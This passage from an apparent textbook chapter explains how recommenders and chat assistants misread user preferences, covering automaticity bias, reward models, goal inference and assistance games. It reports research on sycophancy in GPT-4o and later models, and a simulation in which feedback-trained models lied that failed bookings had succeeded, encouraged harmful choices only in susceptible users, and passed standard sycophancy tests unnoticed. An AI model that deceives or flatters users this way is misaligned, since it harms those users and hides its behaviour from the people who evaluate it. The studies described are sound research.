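Choices made without thinking can mislead a recommender even when nobody overuses anything. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, studied this through people's tendency to favour their own social group. They expected the tendency to be stronger in quick choices, and so expected an algorithm trained on those choices to learn more of it.

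In the first laboratory experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers had randomly paired each film with a stranger's name that signalled race and gender. Some participants had five minutes, with a clock counting down in milliseconds, and were told that this was not much time. Others had fifteen minutes and were told that this was plenty.

Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone from their own group. The gap was 3.1 points among those in a hurry, against a rate of about 18% for films recommended by other groups. Only the gap in the hurried condition was significant at the 5% level, which alone does not show that the two gaps differ. A second experiment with 753 white men gave little support to the hypothesis. The gaps were 0.8 points without the rush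 and 0.5 with it, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. They tested both on the same people, whose choices they had kept out of the training data. The table shows how many places higher the algorithms ranked films recommended by someone from the user's own group.

| Experiment | Trained on hurried choices | Trained on unhurried choices |
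|---|---|---|
| First | 2.7 places | about 1 place |
| Second | 3.3 places | 1.9 places |

All four differences were statistically significant, even in the second experiment, where the human choices had shown no clear bias. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and makes a small bias easier to detect. A slight difference in predicted clicks can also move an item several places in the ranking. However, a chance difference in the training data can affect every ranking the algorithm produces, so the second experiment is stronger evidence about what a recommender may do with people's choices than about the people themselves.

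The researchers also audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people mostly scroll through quickly, while People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose more carefully. A survey of 300 users supported this distinction. In the main American audit, 662 users shared their screens and looked at the first 60 items in their feeds, rating the posts that came from people from "can skip" to "definitely want to see".

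Posts by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher than posts by other friends that the user had rated equally. The researchers detected no bias in friend suggestions, which they checked for 436 of these users. Among 200 users in India, where the audit compared Hindus and Muslims, the News Feed gap was 1.11 places, and friend suggestions again showed no clear gap.

For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race wrote 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed and 59.9% of the ten they had interacted with. A recommender that inferred preferences from interactions would estimate that these users wanted more posts from their own group than they said they did.

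Users may have hidden a preference for their own group when they rated the posts. This is less likely because the researchers had not told them that the study concerned race, and none of the 50 people they asked guessed it. The comparison between the two algorithms is harder to interpret because News Feed and People You May Know differ in many ways besides how much thought users give them. The ratings also measured different things, since users rated how much they wanted to see each post but only how familiar they were with each suggested friend.

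### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem* (2023), Kleinberg, Mullainathan, Raghavan and Jens Ludwig argue that recommenders predict clicks while their designers hope to identify preferences. An inversion problem arises when the goal depends on a mental state that the behavioural data do not measure directly. The designer then has to infer that state from the behaviour, and misreading a binge or a hurried click is an error in that inference.

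The paper compares this with sonar. A submarine commander wants to know how far away an object is but can measure only how long a sound takes to return. Converting that time into a distance requires a theory of how the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Without that theory, the commander could not work out the distance, however many echoes they collected.

More behavioural data can still fail to show what a user wants. The paper imagines a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry reliably restocks the milk, but it also gradually replaces his small bags of Doritos with large ones. He used to buy small bags because he finishes whatever is in the house. Another year of data would give the pantry stronger evidence that he finishes large bags, but not that he is glad to have them.

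Working out what a user wants is a different problem from balancing several goals. A navigation app can weigh a shorter route against lower fuel use because it has data on both. Giving a pantry assistant more objectives would not help unless one of them measured what its owner wanted.

*The Inversion Problem* proposes considering how automatic each behaviour is. Clicking on an article takes little thought, while reading to the end or writing a comment usually takes more. If a type of content gets many clicks but few of the more deliberate responses, the clicks are probably a poor guide to what people want from it.

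Giving more weight to deliberate behaviour reduces the error but does not remove it, because even a comment may be partly impulsive. Suppose users favour their own group by 10 percentage points in clicks and by 6 in comments, and that clicks score 0.9 and comments 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale of automaticity. A straight line through these invented figures puts the bias at 1 point for a fully deliberate choice, which would score 0. If the line flattened out below 0.5, the bias might be 5 points. The data include no behaviour that scores 0, so only a psychological theory could settle which shape is right, and according to the paper, theories precise enough to do this are mostly lacking.

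Partial solutions can be useful. Eye-tracking studies helped researchers measure how much people favour search results near the top of the page, and search engines could then correct for this without knowing everything a searcher wanted. The same correction would help with the runner's training card, which is stuck in fifth place in her briefing, but it would not reveal whether she opened the celebrity card out of interest or habit.

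### Which self should count

The two-selves model counts only the reflective self's gains as utility. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, and that they chose to treat the reflective set as the actual one. A critic could call this paternalistic, because the runner is an adult who keeps choosing to watch videos at midnight, and a provider that treats those choices as mistakes replaces her judgement with its own.

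Many accounts of a person's real interests appeal to what she would want with full information and plenty of time to think. Franklin and colleagues point out that a preference for calm reflection over impulse is itself a preference, and not everyone shares it. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Even someone who favours reflection may do so only mildly, and Franklin and colleagues argue that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong desire. *The Inversion Problem* adds that automatic responses are sometimes better than deliberate ones, especially in familiar situations where people are well practised.

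Counting the impulsive self's pleasure can change which feed is better for the user in this model. At *p* = 0.8, the runner watches four videos that her reflective self considers worthless, and her utility is 1. If each of those videos gives her a pleasure worth *g*, her utility becomes 1 + 4*g*. With *g* = 0.5 she gets 3, still less than the 5 she would get from a feed with no moreishness. With *g* = 1 the two feeds are equally good for her, and with a higher *g* the compulsive feed is better. The dispute is therefore partly about the factual question of whether the extra videos give real pleasure, and partly about how much that pleasure should count.

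One reply to the charge of paternalism is that ranking by clicks also favours some of a user's wants over others. It gives the most influence to whichever wants produce the most clicks, so a provider that keeps ranking this way isn't neutral between her impulses and her plans.

Participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues set their own limits, so a service that enforced them would be following the user's instruction. Overriding a user's behaviour is harder to justify when the provider has to guess what the user wants. *The Inversion Problem* acknowledges that a recommender may have to offer things that people's behaviour suggests they don't want, for instance because most people explore too little and their past choices understate how much they like variety. A provider that acts on this general pattern could still misjudge a particular user.

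A recommender can side with the reflective self and still offer some temptation, as a good host still puts out some crisps. In the example with rising *v*, the best feed had a *p* of 0.5. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) reports an experiment in which recommendations aimed at people's ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks than those aimed at their actual ones, but left people feeling better off. Users reported this themselves, but they were answering a question, so their answers probably came from the reflective self.

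The case for following the reflective self is probably strongest where people disown the impulse, as many would if they learned that they were scrolling past friends of another race. Those friends also have an interest in the ranking, so it shouldn't depend only on the user's pleasure. The case is less clear for late-night gossip. If the runner has set a limit of five videos, a service that stops after the fifth is doing what she asked, and she can change the limit in the morning. If the service hides the gossip because it infers that she would regret watching it, she may never learn of the inference and so be unable to correct it if it is wrong.

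## How stated goals and approval ratings are misread

If behaviour is a poor guide to what someone wants, a provider can ask instead. The runner might give an instruction, such as her request at set-up for help with a half-marathon. She might also fill in a survey about what she would like to see in her briefing, or give a thumbs up to this morning's cards. These are all stated preferences, but she gives them at different moments and about different things, and each can be misread in its own way.

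### Instructions, survey answers and ratings

When people give an instruction, they state a goal and leave out what they take for granted. When the runner asked for help with her training, she didn't mention that she didn't want to run with a fever or miss her sister's birthday. An assistant that read her request literally could satisfy it by booking a long run on the day of the party. Nobody can list every exception in advance, even in longer instructions. But an assistant that guesses what was left out may overreach, for instance by deciding that anyone in training must want to lose weight and hiding the restaurant offers.

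Survey answers tend to express an ideal. When asked what she would like to read, the runner may give a false answer, ticking "science" and "world news" because she wants to look serious, which researchers call social desirability bias. Or she may tick them sincerely because she is thinking about her life in general. Her answer is then an honest statement of a reflective preference, but it may still be a bad forecast of what she will enjoy reading over breakfast.

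Surveys about single items are also limited because users cannot rate everything they see, and it is hard to generalise from the few items they do rate (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*). Providers can train a model to predict the missing answers, but the model will also learn any flaws in the answers it was trained on.

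The people who respond may also differ from those who don't. Suppose that 200 of a briefing's 1,000 users love having gossip first and the other 800 dislike it. If 20% of the first group and 2% of the second rate the briefing accordingly, the provider receives 40 thumbs up and 16 thumbs down. It sees 71% approval for a design that 80% of its users dislike. Real feedback can be hard to interpret for the same reason. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found that worrying conversations made up a growing share of the feedback that users of the chat assistant Claude submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell how much of the increase came from changes in who was sending feedback.

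Users usually rate a response within seconds of seeing it, before they know how things will turn out. If the assistant tells the runner in February that she can still make the race after three missed weeks, she may well give it a thumbs up, and that rating will stay in the log after she hurts her knee in April. Sharma and colleagues found similar cases among Claude's users, some of whom sent personal messages the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

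### Young adults who curated a news feed

Kim and colleagues compared what people say they want from a news feed with what they do in one. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 online in late 2024. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they naturally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types to show how much of each type they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers judged quality mainly by the company NewsGuard's reliability scores for news sources.

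Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but engaged with low-quality sources about as much as with high-quality ones. The researchers then interviewed people who had engaged with low-quality news but had given that type of post one coin or none. The final sample was 20 people aged 19 to 24.

In the interviews, each participant chose one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. The participant named the values that should guide this person's feed, then picked and ordered posts from a set of 15. Afterwards the researchers showed the participant the same posts ranked by the engagement each post had originally received on Facebook.

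The feeds that participants ranked by their stated values overlapped less with the engagement ranking than randomly ordered feeds did (*p* = 0.01), so participants were moving down many of the posts that the engagement ranking had placed near the top. The top posts in participants' feeds came from more trustworthy sources. Their feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement ranking did, although work on ranking by stated preference on Twitter had raised concerns about echo chambers. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying.

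The 20 participants named balance and accuracy most often as the values that mattered, and entertainment least often. Four of them still produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they imagined themselves as a company that wanted to keep people on the site. The other two sincerely wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which outlets were reliable, so their choices of posts were a poor guide to what they wanted.

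Participants mostly blamed the platforms for the gap. They said that controversy attracts engagement, that engagement earns money, and that the most opinionated users react most often and so count for more. One recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then being shown many similar ones. These explanations are plausible for real feeds, but they can't fully account for the gap in the survey, because the researchers, not a platform's ranking, chose the eight posts, including the unreliable ones. Time pressure may have contributed, since participants could see a timer as they reacted and were told to follow their instincts.

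The study cannot show how common the gap is, because it excluded the four people who did not have one. The test for a gap was also easy to meet. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so someone who gave a post one coin had hardly rejected it. The comparison of feeds also favoured stated preferences, because participants judged their own designs against a ranking that was not personalised to anyone. Designing for a fictional user made it easier for participants to speak frankly, but it also changed the question from what they wanted to read to what someone else should see.

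### From ratings to a reward model

Chat assistants depend on stated preferences more directly than most feeds do, because developers use people's judgements of answers to train them. Typically, a person compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Engineers then train a reward model to give each answer a score, *r*, that fits these choices. A standard formula links the scores to the choices:

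P(a person prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the person prefers A, and a lead of 0.41 means 60%.

Suppose that 60% of the time, people choosing between two otherwise similar answers pick the one that agrees with them. Agreement then adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to an answer's score, measured in log-odds. If they pick a correct answer over a wrong one 70% of the time, correctness adds 0.85. Assuming the two effects add up, a correct answer that contradicts the user still scores higher than a wrong one that agrees. But on a hard question, people may notice the error so rarely that they pick the correct answer only 55% of the time. Correctness then adds only 0.20, and the wrong answer that agrees with the user scores higher.

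Training can also amplify a mild preference. In this invented example, people favoured agreement only 60% of the time, but an assistant trained to produce whichever answer scores higher may agree nearly always.

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for excessive agreement, flattery or validation. The ratings that encourage it may come from paid annotators or from users themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that user ratings attract developers because they are free and promise personalisation, and because satisfied users are good for business. But a user is rating an answer about her own quarrel or poem, and the assistant can exploit what she has written about herself, whereas it usually knows nothing personal about an annotator.

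### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the model as validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The weights on these signals shape the model's behavior, much as the weights on clicks and replies shaped the runner's briefing. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and to how recent the training data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

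Combining reward signals can favor flattery even if nobody decides to reward it. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal 0.5, the candid answer wins by 0.05. If the thumbs signal's weight rises to 0.7, the flattering answer wins by 0.05. The thumbs signal may still be useful on most other prompts because, as OpenAI noted, a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong.

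The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of those required for deployment measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. That trial looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of approval the model had just been trained to win. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

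The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later committed to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when user trials looked good.

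This is strong evidence that approval can mislead a developer, because the company that collected the ratings concluded this itself, even though doing so hurt its reputation somewhat. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal in particular, because OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, said only that the signal had "likely" amplified the shift, and did not publish a version of the model trained without the signal.

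### Training on feedback from susceptible users

Williams and colleagues used simulations to isolate the effect of user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and rated each conversation with a thumbs up or down. The researchers retrained the assistant on this feedback and repeated the cycle for several rounds. The conversations covered emotional support, help with bookings, advice on a risky choice, and political questions.

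When all the simulated users rewarded harmful responses, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Users could not see the failure, so they approved of the response without knowing it was false. In the support conversations, users wanted encouragement for something that would hurt them, and the model learned to provide it.

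Few real users would reward that kind of encouragement, so the researchers repeated the support experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to recognise those users from what they had revealed about themselves and encouraged them, but still advised everyone else appropriately.

Personalisation, which providers usually offer as a way of serving each user better, can lead training to reinforce a harmful answer even when only 2% of users are susceptible to it. Suppose the answer raises a susceptible user's rating by 1 and lowers anyone else's by 1. Giving it to everybody changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would discourage it. Giving it only to the susceptible 2% changes the average by +0.02, and training would encourage it because no lower ratings offset this small gain.

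The harm was also hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce that behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the assistant stopped lying about success and began talking users out of the trip.

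The experiment involved no real people, and the researchers designed some of its users to be easy to exploit. It therefore shows what this kind of training can produce if such users exist, but not how often this happens in products. The same pattern of harm also appeared in a second family of models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

### What flattery does to a user's judgement

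People might reasonably approve of a flattering answer if it did them no harm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans to test whether such answers do harm. In two, participants imagined a conflict in which readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chat assistant for eight turns.

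People who talked to the sycophantic assistant rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the other assistant, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 62% and 43% for feeling in the right and 28% and 21% for willingness to make amends. Participants still trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were keener to use it again. In the preprint, which covered two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants also rated its answers 9% higher for quality. A developer who chose between the two assistants by approval would pick the one that left people more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends.

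The experiments measured intentions immediately after a single exchange, so they do not show whether anyone failed to apologise. In the live conversations, the participant might also have been right. The imagined conflicts avoid that problem only by treating the forum's verdict as correct.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in real use. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort someone's view of reality, or lead them to leave moral judgements to the assistant or hand over decisions that ought to express their own values. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in the feedback that users submitted, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs up than average. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study measured the potential for harm, not actual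 harm, and the ratings alone cannot show whether these users were misled or got the help they wanted.

### A more recent model

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and others of its generation, and found that they affirmed what users had done or planned 49% more often than people did. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a later model, GPT-5.4-mini, in November 2026. They ran it without special instructions and with each of three sets of instructions, which told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to be gently supportive, or to agree with users even when that meant being untruthful.

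| Version | General knowledge, no pressure | Accuracy after repeated pushback | Clears both sides of the same conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Gently supportive | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly agreeable | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The versions had about the same knowledge, but they differed greatly in how well they stuck to a correct answer. The last column gives the share of story pairs, each describing one quarrel from opposite sides, in which the model told both narrators that they were not at fault. The ordinary version matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where a neutral model would match it half the time. GPT-5.4-mini was therefore still substantially sycophantic 18 months after the GPT-4o episode, although it is a small model and larger ones may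 do better.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, the accuracy-first version scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. Participants also found the accuracy-first version less respectful than the other three. The two flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. A developer looking only at the ratings would see no reason to make this model more flattering and would be discouraged from making it more accurate.

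### The case for giving people what they approve of

Someone who describes a quarrel to an assistant may want comfort rather than a verdict. Friends often provide it, and we don't usually think they are optimising a proxy. Naveed and Fain's results give this view some support. The version people talked to had no detectable effect on how often they changed their opinions. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the assistant's feedback, and the version had no detectable effect on the quality of the final emails either. On these tasks, the accuracy-first version lost some of users' goodwill without any measured benefit. With about fifty people per version, though, the studies could have missed modest effects, and better advice may do little to improve a short email to a landlord.

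Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. They do not treat deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to let others decide. But they warn that an assistant can disempower a user by replacing her value judgements with its own, even when the aim is to help.

There are still reasons to override a thumbs up in particular cases. The user may later regret what she approved, like the people who wished they had not sent the assistant's messages. She may also have stated a different preference elsewhere. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people most often said they expect of AI, and they stress that their own participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. In a quarrel, the other person gave no rating and may be waiting for an apology, which is a reason to override the thumbs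 up whatever the user really wants.

Much of the conflict might disappear if assistants could be warm without agreeing. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the accuracy-first version for disagreeing or for how it disagreed, because their instructions changed both. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone and content separately. The content of a reply significantly affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but whether it sounded warm or machine-like did not. This suggests that a provider could let users choose the tone, as OpenAI proposed after the GPT-4o episode when it promised a choice of personalities. The runner could then choose a cheerful coach that would still tell her three missed weeks have put the race in doubt.

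## Whether a user's goal can be inferred at all

Clicks and ratings can both mislead a provider about what a user wants, since people click on impulse and approve of flattery. A provider with an accurate model of how people choose might be able to correct for both by using goal inference, which means finding the goal that, under that model, best explains a user's behaviour. Researchers usually represent the goal as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the user. They often call the method inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it.

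### The noisy-choice model

The simplest model assumes that people always choose the best option. A more forgiving one, known as Boltzmann rationality, assumes only that they choose better options more often:

P(A) = e^(β × *r*_A) / (the sum of e^(β × *r*) over all the options)

Here *r* is the reward of an option and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a very high β she almost never makes a mistake. With two options and β = 1, this is the formula that links ratings to a reward model's scores.

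If the runner opens the celebrity card (A) rather than the training card (B) on three mornings out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, so β times the reward gap must equal ln 3, or about 1.10. The size of the gap then depends on the value we assume for β.

| Assumed β | Inferred gap, *r*_A − *r*_B |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 |
| −1 | −1.10 |

All four rows fit the log equally well. Another year of mornings would let us estimate the "three out of four" more precisely but would not help us choose between the rows. In the last row, the runner prefers training and tends to pick the worse option. That would be a strange way to describe a whole person, but it is less strange for someone at midnight whose impulsive self keeps opening videos that her reflective self regrets.

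If we assume that β is positive, the celebrity card comes out ahead whatever the value of β. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved a general version of this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the noisy-choice model is wrong only about β, the inferred goal still ranks every possible plan in the right order. If the model is wrong in other ways, but the person still chooses the best action more often than any other, the inferred goal still ranks the best plan first, though it may rank the rest wrongly.

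The ranking can go wrong if the runner is more careful at some times than at others. Say her β is 0.5 in the morning rush and 1 in the evening, when she picks a podcast over the training card 80% of the time. Her true reward gaps over the training card are then 2.20 for gossip and 1.39 for the podcast. An assistant that assumes β = 1 all day infers gaps of 1.10 for gossip and 1.39 for the podcast. It predicts her morning and evening choices correctly, but wrongly ranks the podcast above gossip, a comparison she never made.

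### Separating goals from biases

Since people have biases, an assistant might try to infer the biases along with the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed why behaviour alone cannot determine both. They describe a person as a reward function and a "planner", which contains all her rationality and biases and turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

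For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them. At least three explanations therefore fit the runner's log perfectly:

- She wants exactly what she taps on and always chooses well.
- She wants nothing at all and taps by reflex.
- She wants the opposite of what she taps on and always chooses as badly as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data on the person's behavior cannot help. They also show that, without assumptions about how the person's goals lead to their actions, any choice the assistant makes could be at least half as bad as its worst possible mistake.

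Scientists often deal with this ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the goal and planner. Any pair that explains the runner's behaviour can also generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The absurd explanations are nearly that simple, because a program that describes what she does needs only a few more lines to specify that she wants to do exactly that, or that she wants nothing.

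A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify which biases she has and how strong they are. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay for something, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, so the explanation has to include an answer for many disputed cases.

The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on it, because simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its reverse. If we put a minus sign in front of the goal and another in front of the planner, they cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. The program is barely longer, but the assistant now believes that the runner wants the opposite of what she wants. These results hold for any "reasonable" programming language,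 a condition that excludes languages built to make one favoured explanation short.

People guess each other's goals fairly well and often agree about who is behaving irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Nobody can derive these assumptions from observation alone, so inferring goals is possible only after someone has supplied them. Asking the runner doesn't avoid this, because her answer is also behaviour. "I regret reading that" is evidence of regret only if we assume that people who say such things usually mean them.

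### Small errors in the model of the user

Any model of human choice will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters how much damage a small error does. A model has to specify a discount rate, meaning how much less a person values a benefit because it comes later. Suppose the runner opens a celebrity card worth 1 to her now exactly as often as a training card that benefits her in ten weeks. If each week of delay cuts a benefit's value to her by 10%, the training benefit must be worth 2.87 to her when it arrives. If each week cuts it by 5%, the benefit is worth only 1.67. In race week, an assistant that had to choose between the race and a dinner worth 2 would keep the race under the first assumption and the dinner under the second.

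Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that none of the standard models guarantees finding the best plan if the discount rate is wrong, but they expected a nearly correct rate to give a nearly correct goal. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two goals on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the goals rank all plans identically. Any error in the discount rate, however small, can put the inferred goal at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, where the two have almost nothing in common.

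A goal can contain rewards that cancel out. For example, it might include a bonus of 1,000 this week and a penalty of 1,111 next week. For someone who values next week at 90% of this week, these cancel out, so they don't affect her choices and her behaviour cannot reveal them. At 91%, the penalty outweighs the bonus by 11, which is far more than the rewards she actually cares about if those are only 1 or 2. With larger bonuses and penalties, a much smaller error in the rate could have the same effect.

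No runner has a goal like that, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the goals considered might avoid the problem, as long as the true goal is still among them. Their theorems concern the worst case and don't show how large the error usually is, but they show that a model of choice can fit behaviour closely even when the goal inferred with it is far from the real one.

### Options the user never had

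A choice is informative only when compared with what else the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

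The mistake can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a user who dislikes loud music is on a train with no signal. Her music app tried to download three songs with loudness 5, 6 and 7, but only the 7 arrived. Her phone also holds two older songs with loudness 8 and 9. She plays the 7 because it is the quietest of the three she has. The assistant initially treats it as equally likely that she likes quiet music (each unit of loudness lowers her utility by 1) or loud music (each unit raises it by 1), and it assumes noisy choice with β = 1.

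| Songs the assistant thinks she could play | Probability that she likes quiet music | Probability that she likes loud music |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 (correct) | 88% | 12% |
| 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 50% | 50% |
| 5, 6, 7 | 12% | 88% |

With the correct list, the assistant sees that she chose the quietest song and correctly infers that she wants quiet music. If it thinks the whole download arrived and has forgotten the older songs, her choice appears to be the loudest, so it infers that she wants loud music. With the longer list, her choice falls in the middle and the assistant learns nothing, which is much better than inferring the opposite of what she wants.

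Freedman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated a robot that learned from a person's routes across small grids. The robot did worst when the list of options it assumed she had left out some of her real ones and included a better one she didn't have. It then lost 2.06 units of reward on average, compared with 0.23 when the list included the better option but also contained all her real ones. A few large losses account for much of the 2.06 average, since the median loss was zero for every type of error. Some errors cancel out, so the robot's average loss is zero if the person would have chosen the same thing from either of two lists and the robot is equally likely to mistake each list for the other.

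Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a longer list. This makes the worst mistakes less likely, but it isn't safe, as the peanuts show. A feed makes the shopper's mistake if it counts the card in fifth place as rejected when the runner never scrolled that far. Sometimes the person picks something that isn't on the system's list. The system can then detect that the list is wrong and fall back on a cautious default.

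### Assistance games

These problems are worst for a system that infers a goal once and then pursues it as if it were certain. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an alternative, now usually called an assistance game. In this game, a human and an assistant receive the same payoff, but only the human knows the goal that determines it.

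The assistant begins with a probability for each possible goal and updates these as the human acts, speaks or corrects it. It chooses the action with the highest expected payoff across the goals that remain possible. It shares her payoff, so it has a reason to ask when unsure and to stop when she objects, since her objection is evidence that it has misread her. The human can also choose her actions partly to inform the assistant, whereas in ordinary goal inference the system treats her as if she were acting alone.

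For example, the runner types "move my long run to the weekend". The assistant assigns a 70% probability to her meaning Saturday and 30% to Sunday. The right day is worth 10 to her, the wrong day is worth nothing, and having to read and answer a question subtracts 2.

If the assistant picks Saturday, the expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it asks first, it gets the day right, for a payoff of 10 − 2 = 8, so it should ask. If it were more than 80% sure of the day, it would do better to choose without asking.

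| Situation | Act on Saturday | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 7 | 8 |
| The wrong day clashes with a family party and costs her 10 | 4 | 8 |
| She can correct a wrong day, at a cost of 3 | 9.1 | 8 |
| The assistant misunderstands one answer in ten | 7 | 7 |
| The question costs her 4, because she is driving | 7 | 6 |

In the third row, the assistant should act even though it is no more certain than before, because she will correct any mistake. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does. Asking whether she likes hills might teach it a lot about her, but would not help it choose the day.

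In the last row, if the assistant doesn't know that she is driving, it will still put the cost of interrupting her at 2 and ask, leaving her worse off than if it had guessed. The assistant therefore has to infer the cost of an interruption as well as her goal.

### Confident and wrong

An assistant in this game is only as good as its model of the user. The runner skipped 21 training cards during her three weeks of flu. Suppose the assistant starts out 90% sure that she still wants to race. Under its model, she skips each card with probability 0.7 if she still wants to race and 0.9 if she has given up, independently of the other mornings. Each skipped card then multiplies the odds that she has given up by 0.9/0.7. After 21 skipped cards, those odds have grown about 196-fold, and the assistant is 96% sure that she has abandoned the race.

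A single illness actually explains all 21 mornings, but the model leaves out illness and counts each morning as new evidence. With the payoffs in the first row of the table, the assistant asks only when it is less than 80% sure, so it would now drop the training cards without checking. Its uncertainty was supposed to make it ask, but the wrong model removed that uncertainty. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the same danger, citing work by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which a wrong model of the human's goal led to confident but disastrous decisions.

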